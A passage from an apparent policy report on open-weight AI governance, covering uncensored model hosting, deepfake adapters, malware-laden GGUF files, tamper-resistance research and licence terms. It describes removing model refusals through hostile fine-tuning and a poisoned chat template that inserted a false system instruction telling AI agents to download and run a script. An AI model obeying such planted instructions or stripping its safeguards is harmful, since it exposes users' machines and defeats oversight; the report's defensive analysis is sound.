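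Restrictions on closed models may delay wide access to their capabilities by only a few months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. A few months can still be useful if defenders use them to fix flaws. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 was released.

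### The dispute over models without safeguards

The removed GLM-5.3 derivative was one of many. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted at least 6,500 models without safeguards, tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". They amounted to about 0.2% of the 3.27 million public model repositories on the site in November. The count relies on uploaders' tags, so it misses untagged models. It also counts a tiny model the same as GLM-5.3 and doesn't measure how many people use either.

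Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Whether the 6,500 models break it depends largely on what "designed" means. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, calls them "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing them "turns a model into an answering machine". On this view, the modifier has designed a model to answer questions, and whoever asks a malicious question is responsible for it. Hugging Face's trouble with commercial models in July somewhat supports this argument, because its staff needed a model that would handle real attack material.

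The critics are more concerned with distribution. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering the finished models to everybody. He calls a collection of such models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, worries that anyone, whatever their intentions, can now get capabilities close to the best available. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped provide the scientific basis for the removal technique, feels "a bit torn".

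Woodward's gap is probably wide for some models and narrow for others. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove GLM-5.3's refusals and estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. That is a modest extra cost for a group that can already pay for the data-centre hardware needed to run the model. Someone with a laptop and no training may have no practical way to alter a small model, so taking down the ready-made copies could deter them. Small models are also less capable of harm. A platform that wanted to slow down amateurs would start with small models, but one worried about serious attacks would start with large models, where removal is least likely to stop anyone.

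The October removal fits a rule based on how an uploader markets a model, though the policy refers to design and the derivative that stayed up was marketed in much the same terms. Moderators can apply a marketing rule quickly because they only have to read the page. The rule keeps out products openly sold for crime and makes them harder for beginners to find. But an uploader can satisfy it by choosing a more neutral name, without making the weights any less dangerous.

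Testing each model's behaviour would catch the renamed copies, but it would be expensive across millions of repositories, and the platform would have to decide what counts as failing. If a model fails when it answers most harmful requests, many raw base models might also fail, because they have never had any safety training, and researchers use these models every day. If a model fails when simple techniques get past its refusals, the platform would also have to remove the original GLM-5.3.

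A platform could gate every model that has one of the three tags. People with a legitimate use could still get the files, and the platform would have a record of who downloaded them. Uploaders might respond by dropping the tags, which would make the models harder to find and count. The GLM-5.3 derivative that remained available in October was already behind a similar gate that required little more than a click.

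### Models made to imitate real people

Platforms can more easily justify removing models for sexual deepfakes than general assistants without refusals, because a model built to produce images of one person has a much narrower purpose. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched model descriptions on Hugging Face and Civitai and identified almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to imitate identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of roughly 430 downloads each.

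About 96% of the variants targeted women, from international celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and many descriptions indicated that the model was meant for making intimate images without consent. The makers typically trained a small adapter for Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of open-weight image generators. This took as few as 20 pictures of the victim and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. The study relied on metadata, so it didn't establish how many people had used each variant or for what, and it would have missed variants with innocuous names.

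These models already broke the platforms' terms of service, so the problem was enforcement. In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, under pressure from its payment processors. This rule was easier to apply than one based on sexual intent, because moderators no longer had to guess how a customer meant to use a model of an actor. It also ruled out some harmless uses, such as satire.

Civitai could remove the banned models from its own site, but its users had saved copies. Two months later, Emanuel Maiberg of the news site 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025) that users had re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face. The files were easy to save and move in bulk because they were small. The women the models imitated had to seek removal again from a second company. The ban probably still did some good, because people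 browsing Civitai for pictures no longer came across the models.

In June 2026, Shakeel Hashim reported in *Transformer* that Hugging Face was hosting "nudification" tools aimed at senior US political figures, including a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet.

An adapter works only with its base image generator, so a service that runs image generators for customers can refuse to load adapters of real people. Platforms lack this advantage with GLM-5.3. The refusal again doesn't affect anyone who runs the generator at home on a suitable graphics card, and image generators are small enough for many people to do so.

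### Malicious files and the speed of removal

Malware, such as a model file that steals passwords, shows how well removal works when almost nobody disputes the policy. On 26 November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two accounts. They had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day, according to Düzgün (2026) in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. The word "victims" in the title overstates the finding. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and a download doesn't prove an infection, so the number of computers the attacks reached is unknown.

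All five were in GGUF, a common format for running models at home, which packs the weights and the chat template into one file. All five were advertised as having no safeguards. An account called Mir2k supplied two of them, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Each had a Windows program hidden after the end of the model data, in a part of the file that the usual software never reads. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam.

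Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with ordinary chat templates. On 26 November the account replaced the templates with ones that instructed the model to begin every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran that command, it unpacked the hidden program. The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted AI agents instead. When the words "What is" appeared in a user's message, the template inserted a false system instruction for the agent to download and run a script.

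Mir2k changed the templates after a delay, so checking files only when they arrived would have missed the change. Someone who inspected the template on 24 November would have found nothing wrong. Pinning a version would have protected a user from the new template but left the hidden program on the disk. Hugging Face's virus scan was not much help either. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that, according to the platform's documentation, the scan covers only files smaller than two gigabytes. One of Mir2k's models had nine billion weights, which would take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits each.

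The rate of five in 3.27 million is reassuring, but it covers only the kind of attack the scan was looking for. The 16,977 models flagged in Nguyen and colleagues' study were a much broader group, and many may contain no deliberate attack. Two days before the scan, an account published a fake Llama model whose files stole login details. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories connected with that campaign the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). One of the campaign's models contained no weights, and the platform gave no warning about it.

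A same-day response limits the damage only if few people find the file first. In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of a real OpenAI release almost word for word and added a program that stole data from Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that it was among Hugging Face's top trending repositories and showed more than 200,000 downloads before the platform removed it. Automated downloads may have inflated that number, but the platform's own trending list had still been promoting the file to visitors. A short delay before new accounts can appear on that list would have inconvenienced honest uploaders very little.

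Hugging Face had disabled all five of the November models by the 29th, three days after the scan. That day, KIberblick found one of timdedid's files still available on Ollama, another site where people download models to run at home. The file had been downloaded 173 times. KIberblick identified it without running it, by comparing its SHA-256 hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, with the one Düzgün had published, and the two matched.

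Ollama could have made the same comparison automatically if Hugging Face had sent it the hash along with a warning. Sharing hashes would help other sites find identical copies of malware or a banned deepfake adapter with little effort. It would work less well against the uncensored Alder-Support, because anyone re-uploading that model could avoid a match by quantising it again first.

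## Safeguards built in before release

Quantising a model changes its hash but leaves most of what it learned in training intact. Anything that Alder's developer builds into the weights before release therefore goes with every copy, including those that no platform or provider controls. The developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or train the model to resist tampering. It can also attack its own model to see how much harm the model could do, or release it in stages. Both can help the developer decide what to fix, or whether to release the weights at all, though neither changes the copies by itself.

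Tse and colleagues argue that the developer of an open-weight model needs a wider margin of safety before release. If a closed model turns out to be somewhat more dangerous than expected, restricted access and monitoring limit some of the risk. An open-weight model lacks that protection, so its developer should take extra precautions at a lower level of dangerous capability.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

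Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights, and a little more training can get the model to answer. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge.

To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They wanted the models to know little about the biology behind biological weapons. They used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on related subjects, as a safer stand-in for that knowledge.

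The filter first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small AI classifier then read the rest and rejected those it rated as risky. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

The team trained one model on unfiltered data and another on data without any of the documents the blocklist had flagged, which were 8 to 9% of the total. For a third, they used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged, but only in the last stage of training. For comparison, they also protected some models with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

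The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material, using 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with only the later protection. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back, whereas it quickly undid circuit breaking. The researchers found no overall loss from filtering on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but they warn that discarding so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

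The hostile fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing cost would not deter many attackers, but the difficulty of finding the right text might. The WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. They don't know how much of it an attacker would need.

A model can also use information it never learned. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, likewise identifies online search as a limit on what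 safeguards built in during training can guarantee.

This gap may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right paper can also read it. But experts get more out of a library than beginners do. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks background knowledge has the same disadvantage when it searches on a complex real-world task.

It was also unclear whether filtering would work on larger models, which might learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering became more effective as models grew. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so an article on cell biology could stay in the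 data without its sentence about a disease. The largest filtered model was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing. The models filtered by token could still learn to refuse medical questions. These results are encouraging, but GLM-5.3 is about 400 times the size of the largest model in the study.

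OpenAI had less success filtering the training data for gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Yet *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Filtering may have worked better in *Deep Ignorance* because it removed nearly all the text on the subject rather than half. Casper and colleagues say such comparisons are hard to make because developers often don't publish how much they filtered.

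Filtering training data is poorly suited to faults that don't depend on specific facts. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise knowledge to explain a laboratory technique, but not to be rude or comply with a harmful request. Filtering can also remove knowledge that a model needs for safety. If Alder had not been trained on text about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, it couldn't explain how to make the gas, but it also couldn't warn a customer about the danger. The problem is larger in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills.

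### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer whose model already has dangerous knowledge can try to make its safeguards harder to remove. Two methods from 2024 looked promising at first. RepNoise pushes the model's internal representation of harmful answers towards random noise. Its creators reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, described it as the first method to prove robust in the paper's own rigorous tests.

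Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated some of the original attacks on both methods. They ran each attack five times, shuffling the order of the fine-tuning examples. Some runs failed, as the original papers had reported, but others broke the defences. The TAR model initially scored about 25% on the biosecurity test, no better than guessing. After the best run of each of three attacks, it scored over 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. A real attacker could also try several times and keep the best result.

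TAR also had serious side effects. The protected model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence can withstand, as makers of safes do. For example, a TL-15 rating means that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

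More systematic tests gave similar results. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered 21 open-weight models in nine ways, two of which were harmless fine-tuning. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and method. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score for general knowledge and reasoning.

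All the models, including five with built-in defences, had worst scores above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the protected model scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the unprotected one. The team also built seven defences into each of three models, and none withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful.

These defences may be better at preventing accidents. In a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. An attacker would not keep to such limits, but they are closer to what happens when a software firm trains a model on transcripts that include a few bad examples.

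Casper and colleagues found the same gap between claims and later tests across the field. Papers that propose a defence often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but in tests by other teams, defences have resisted several hundred at most. The 10,000 steps reported in *Deep Ignorance* also warrant caution, because the figure comes from attacks by its own authors and *TamperBench* did not study filtered models.

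### Attacking the model before deciding on release

Developers often report the rate at which a new model refuses harmful requests. That rate describes the model as released, but an attacker can alter an open-weight model before using it. A worst-case test measures what the model can do after the developer has fine-tuned it for harm.

Wallace and colleagues ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning experts, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little effect on its abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

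The most important comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means giving beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats. The biology version of gpt-oss improved substantially but did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models performed about equally. The cybersecurity version barely improved and solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

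The study concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models, and OpenAI considered the results when deciding to release the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better with more data or more elaborate tools. They also warn developers not to judge a release only by how much it adds to what is already available, because small increases can add up to a dangerous level.

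A worst-case test that finds a serious danger is more informative than one that doesn't. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, recommends that before testing, developers describe the assumed attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Without that description, readers might take a reassuring result about a lone amateur as evidence about a government laboratory. A reassuring result can also go out of date, because attackers can apply techniques from 2027 to weights released in 2025.

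In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 a month after its weights were public, so the results could be used to warn people but not to change the release.

Developers could use the same approach to check whether ordinary fine-tuning accidentally weakens a model's safeguards. Before publishing Alder, its developer could fine-tune copies on customer-service conversations, translations and computer code, then test whether they still refused dangerous requests. If most copies no longer did, the developer could try to strengthen the refusals or at least warn people who modify the model. The results would also help settle the argument with the software firm over whether the weakness came with the model.

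### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer gradually widens access to a model while keeping the weights on its own servers. Alder's developer might begin with 50 invited companies, then open a paid service to everyone, and publish the weights three months later. Until the weights are published, it can roll back a faulty version, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Z.AI's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 was a short version of this approach.

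The length of a useful trial depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* conversations is:

*chance of appearing = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

A fault that appears once in a million conversations has a 63% chance of appearing in a trial of one million conversations and a 95% chance in a trial of three million. Somebody then has to notice the fault and report it. These odds hold only if people in the trial use the model much as later users will. Hardly anyone will paste in Alder's odd string by accident, so even a long trial could miss it. The developer would do better to pay specialists to search for such strings during the trial.

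Trial users can also reveal problems with modified versions if the developer lets them fine-tune the model on its servers. Casper and colleagues mention this as one possible stage. They also discuss splitting a model so that some layers run on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's. The user then can't run the model alone, and the developer can shut it down. However, sending data back and forth slows the model, and attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing layers. The developer could also publish the model in an encrypted form that works only with inputs the developer has encrypted, but current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights.

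The developer loses these powers when it publishes the weights. A fraudster who knows that the developer is monitoring the trial can wait until then. A staged release is therefore better for finding faults that affect ordinary users than for predicting deliberate misuse.

### What early action can replace

The four measures differ in how much they help with each kind of fault:

| Measure | Inherited fault | Introduced fault | Removed safeguard |
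|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Can prevent faults that depend on specific knowledge | Missing knowledge stayed missing after harmless fine-tuning in one study | Leaves less dangerous knowledge for an attacker to uncover |
| Tamper-resistant training | Does not cure faults it was not designed for | May reduce accidental loss of refusals | Has failed against strong attacks |
| Worst-case testing | Can find dangerous abilities before release | Can find weak refusals if the developer also tries harmless fine-tuning | Estimates the possible harm but does not prevent it |
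| Staged release | Can find faults that ordinary use brings out | Helps if trial users can fine-tune the model | Helps little, because attackers can wait |

Action before release is most valuable against the removal of safeguards, because later remedies do little about it. If Alder never learned a dangerous subject, removing its refusals will not supply the missing knowledge. If worst-case testing shows that the model would be too dangerous without its refusals, the developer can keep the weights private, which is more effective than any later remedy.

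Before release, the developer can test for faults that fine-tuning may introduce, but only with the kinds of fine-tuning it thinks to try, so the software firm still has to test Alder-Support.

Safeguards built in before release are least able to replace a later remedy when every test misses an inherited fault. Alder's developer could filter its data carefully, attack its own model and run a three-month trial without finding the odd string. If a customer discovers the string a year later, none of that work will repair the copies already in use. A rule that excused careful developers from helping later would settle their duties on release day, before they had seen how most people would use the model.

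Alder's developer can make fixing the model later much easier by keeping the training data, code and tests it used before release. It can then retrain the model and check the result without first rebuilding them.

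## Licence terms that require updates or forbid uses

Alder's developer has the training data and can produce a corrected version, but nobody who holds the old version has to install the new one. A licence could require them to. A licence is the document in which a developer permits people to copy, change and use a model under certain conditions. It can also require them to impose the same conditions on anyone they pass the model to.

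### What the terms require

CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), a Responsible AI License (RAIL) written for the image generator Stable Diffusion, has most of the terms a developer might want. An attachment forbids uses including exploiting minors, spreading falsehoods to hurt people, harassing others and giving medical advice. The limits also cover derivatives, including a new model trained on the original's output. Anyone who shares the model or a derivative, or runs it as an online service, must include the same limits in their own terms "as an enforceable provision". They must also provide a copy of the licence and mark any files they changed.

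Under clause 7, the licensor (whoever grants the permission) reserves the right to restrict forbidden use "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically. These powers have little effect on a copy stored on someone else's computer. But users must also "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model", which makes whoever holds the copy responsible for updating it.

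If Alder had this licence, the software firm would have to make reasonable efforts to use the corrected Alder. The firm could still argue that it didn't have to retrain Alder-Support, because clause 7 mentions only the model, while other clauses also mention derivatives. The only terms the firm must include in its own licence are the forbidden uses, so it could supply Alder-Support to the retailer without requiring the retailer to update it. The developer provides the model "as is" and doesn't promise to correct anything.

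The duty to update came from BigScience, the research project behind the language model BLOOM, according to the RAIL Initiative, which publishes licences of this kind. BigScience intended it for critical failures, when users would need to move to a version that fixed the problem. But the wording covers every new version, and people objected that they might have to pay for constant updates, even to a worse model. Yannic Kilcher, who made GPT-4chan, proposed a revision without the duty. The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022) appeared three months after the original, and Stability AI's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2023) covers the later image generator SDXL 1.0. The duty remains in the original licence, which was still among the 20 most common in the data behind *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*.

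A clause closer to BigScience's purpose would apply only to versions that the developer marks as safety corrections. It could let holders use a patch or a filter instead of the new version, and require them to pass the same duty on to anyone they give the model to. It would still work only for holders who heard about the correction.

The bans on certain uses address a different problem, deliberate misuse, but don't cover all of it. The CompVis licence restricts what people do with a model, and its list of forbidden uses doesn't mention removing refusals. The person who made the uncensored Alder-Support would break the licence by leaving the use restrictions out of the new model's terms, but probably not by the retraining alone.

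### How often the terms survive

Most popular models have no such limits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow almost any use. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, a developer's list of forbidden uses. Most of these policies were part of a custom licence, such as the one for Meta's Llama.

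Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 models. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for them, but the model cards and licences don't mention it, and most of the models use the Apache 2.0 licence. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for such a policy, because it grants broad rights, doesn't require anyone to accept it and already lists all the conditions for sharing the work. A company that read only the licence could reasonably conclude that it was free to ignore the policy.

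Licence restrictions also disappear as people modify models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared licences across 320,065 pairs of parent models and their derivatives, and found that they differed in 14.98% of cases. Most changes were from commercial or restrictive licences to permissive ones or to "copyleft" licences, which require derivatives to stay open on the same terms. Developers most often replaced Google's Gemma licence with Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Gemma's terms require anyone who shares a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. The study suggests that market pressure and developers' habits outweigh the fear of legal action.

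Some of these licence changes may be legitimate. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats a non-RAIL licence on the child of a RAIL model as a conflict, because the child's licence omits the required limits on use. But a modifier may use different terms if they keep those limits, and a comparison of licence names would miss a custom licence that kept them. A change from Gemma to MIT is harder to justify, since MIT has no limits on use.

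Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, checked licence texts as well as names. They followed 133,812 descendants on Hugging Face of 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses. Public evidence of the restrictions halved about every 1.31 steps down the family tree. They define the "governance horizon" as the depth beyond which at least 80% of models lack enough public evidence for anyone to tell which restrictions apply, and they found it at seven steps.

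That number overstates how durable the terms are. Only 38% of models had enough evidence after a single step. The share was sometimes above half at two to four steps, then fell to 26% at six and 9% at seven. Xu and colleagues stress that a restriction may still apply in law after the evidence has gone, but people who modify a model are unlikely to follow a term they haven't been told about.

A platform could restore some of the missing information. In the team's simulations, copying a known ancestor's terms to models with no clear licence did not move the horizon when the platform reached fewer than half of those models. Many families had no ancestor with clear terms to copy. Requiring every such model to declare a licence, and assuming restrictions where nothing was known, worked better. When the platform reached 75% of the models, this moved the horizon to about 20 steps on average, though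 the results varied widely. Assuming restrictions would also impose them on some models whose makers never wanted any.

### Suing a modifier two steps away

Suppose Alder's licence forbids fraud and requires anyone who shares the model to pass on that ban, but the stranger who made the uncensored Alder-Support offers it to fraudsters with no limits on its use. The stranger got the model from the software firm and has never dealt with Alder's developer.

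A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The software firm accepted Alder's terms by clicking a button on the official download page, but the stranger agreed, at most, to the firm's terms. If the firm included the limit on fraud, it may have a claim against the stranger. If it left the limit out, the developer may have a claim against the firm. The developer has no contract with the stranger in either case. A stranger who used a re-uploaded copy may have no agreement with anybody, because people often re-upload models with the licence changed or missing (Henderson and Lemley, 2024, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*).

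Copyright would close this gap because it binds even people who never agreed to a licence. Someone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission, and can lose it by breaking certain conditions. Open-source software licences rely on this. But Henderson and Lemley think US copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. The law requires a human author, and an automated training process sets the weights. It also excludes purely functional things, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. The software that runs a model probably is protected, but users can easily switch to another program.

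A developer could reply that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though nobody writes it by hand. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is mostly a translation of a program that a person did write, whereas weights have no such original. A developer could also argue that the weights contain copyrighted training material, but it usually doesn't own that material, and the argument would help authors who are suing AI companies for copying their work.

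By 2026, courts had not settled whether copyright covers model weights (Chae and colleagues) or what counts as a "derivative" of a model. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines Kurdish speech models fine-tuned from weights that carry a non-commercial restriction. It notes that, without a ruling on derivatives, even converting such a model to lower precision is open to argument.

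The developer's contract claim against the software firm could fail too. In the US, federal copyright law overrides some state contract claims, to stop companies from using contracts to create private copyrights in things that Congress left free. Courts disagree about which claims it overrides. In 1996 a federal appeals court upheld a licence that banned commercial use of a database. In 2022 another rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had broken its terms by copying song transcriptions. Henderson and Lemley think bans on building competing models are the most likely to be overridden. A ban on impersonating real people is more likely to survive, because it protects privacy and doesn't simply control copying.

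Termination may not achieve much either, since the model file still runs afterwards. Breaking Llama's use policy can end the user's licence, but the CompVis licence grants an irrevocable copyright licence and has no general termination clause. If copyright protects the weights, anyone who keeps copying them after termination infringes it, and a court could order them to stop. Without copyright protection, someone who never agreed to the licence didn't need permission in the first place and loses nothing when it ends.

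The developer may also have little reason to sue. Someone who breaches the licence may be anonymous or have no money, and the developer would struggle to put a figure on its loss. People defrauded with the model's help have lost more, but they aren't parties to the licence. Henderson and Lemley add that many AI companies train on material scraped from websites, sometimes against those sites' terms. If such a company persuaded a court to enforce its own posted terms, it would strengthen the websites' case against it.

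As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its limits on harmful use. Stable Diffusion was an obvious case for enforcement, since its licences prohibit the kind of abuse involved in making sexual images of people without their consent, and people were openly using it for that. The San Francisco City Attorney eventually sued the owners of websites offering such images, under California's law on unfair business practices. In 2023, Meta sent copyright notices asking for the removal of unofficial copies of Llama, but it gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices.

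### Why firms may comply anyway

A licence term of doubtful validity can still influence a company that has something to lose. The furniture retailer has a reputation, customers and perhaps a lawyer who reads licences. If Alder's terms require safety corrections, installing one may be cheaper than testing the term in court. An inference provider with large business customers would have even more reason to comply, because those customers may ask whether it has the right to run the model. This argument assumes that firms are cautious, and the evidence of licence drift suggests that many modifiers are not, but someone who uploads a hobby project has much less to lose than a company selling a service.

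Most of these companies would not misuse the model deliberately, so a duty to update suits them better than a list of forbidden uses. Such a duty could prompt a busy firm to deal with an inherited fault it might otherwise ignore.

Licences can also help platforms decide what to remove. The RAIL Initiative advises developers who find a derivative without the required limits to contact its maker first, in case the omission was a mistake, and then to ask the platform to consider taking it down. A moderator can check for missing limits much more easily than judge whether a model is dangerous. The uncensored Alder-Support could fail such a check without anyone testing the model, but its maker could then add the missing text and upload it again.

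Some terms also make derivative models easier to trace. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires their names to begin with "Llama". If modifiers follow this rule, the name shows which family a model belongs to, which would help a developer looking for people to warn.

Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models. Their version would cover rights other than copyright, replace the usual copyright notice with a model card and attach a use policy. This would remove the conflict between Apache and policies like Alibaba's, but it would not give the developer a contract with people who never accepted the terms. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that violations are hard to detect and that national laws differ, so they would also ask people to accept the terms before downloading, let users report abuse and have platforms restrict models repeatedly linked to it.

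Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to prohibit harmful uses directly. A statute binds people who have no contract with the developer, and it doesn't leave companies to decide what everyone else may do. A licence's ban on medical advice, for example, could stop a hospital from using a model that would help patients. The RAIL Initiative replies that the hospital can ask the developer for separate permission. However, a licence can restrict some disinformation and hate speech that the US Constitution prevents legislators from banning.

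### Licences that can be changed or revoked

Permissive licences grant perpetual and irrevocable rights. A developer that discovers a fault after releasing a model under one therefore cannot add a duty to install a correction or withdraw permission to use the faulty version. It can put new terms on its next version, but the RAIL Initiative warns that moving a widely used release from a permissive licence to a restrictive one may drive people away or lead them to build on an earlier version.

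California's AI Transparency Act requires certain AI providers to make their systems able to add hidden marks that identify AI-generated content, and to require licensees by contract to preserve that ability. As Henderson and Lemley explain, a provider that knows a licensee has removed it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The statute itself imposes this duty to stop, so the duty doesn't depend on copyright in the weights. It may not cover someone who got an altered copy from someone else and never had a licence to revoke. The 96 hours also begin only when the provider learns of the change, which may never happen with an open-weight model.

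The main objection to revocable licences is that nobody can safely build on rights that another company may take away. The software firm spent money training Alder-Support, and the retailer built its customer service around it. If Alder's developer could revoke the licence at will, it could use a minor fault as an excuse to shut out a competitor or demand payment. A new owner of the developer could do the same. Careful firms might instead choose a model with irrevocable terms, even if it was less safe, and the developer would then have no influence over them.

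A narrower power to revoke would be easier to accept. The licence could allow revocation only for a serious fault that an independent body had confirmed, only for the faulty version, and only after the developer had offered a free correction and allowed time to install it. The software firm would then have to pay for retraining but would keep its right to use Alder. If the developer had gone out of business, it could not offer a correction, so the firm could keep using the old version with a filter.

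## Duties of developers and modifiers under the EU AI Act

A statute can bind people who never accepted a licence. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. Alder is a general-purpose model, and the retailer's chat window is a system built with it. The Act's express duty to correct faults covers only systems it classes as high-risk, and does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of general-purpose models have other duties, which are heavier for the largest models.

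The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a law called the Digital Omnibus. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text, which postpones the rules for high-risk systems and bans some systems that make sexual images. The law does not change the main duties of model developers or the European Commission's power to request a model's recall.

### Who counts as a provider

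The Act places most of its duties on the *provider*. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Supplying a model counts only if it is done "in the course of a commercial activity", so a company that gives away weights can be a provider, but a hobbyist who does the same may not be.

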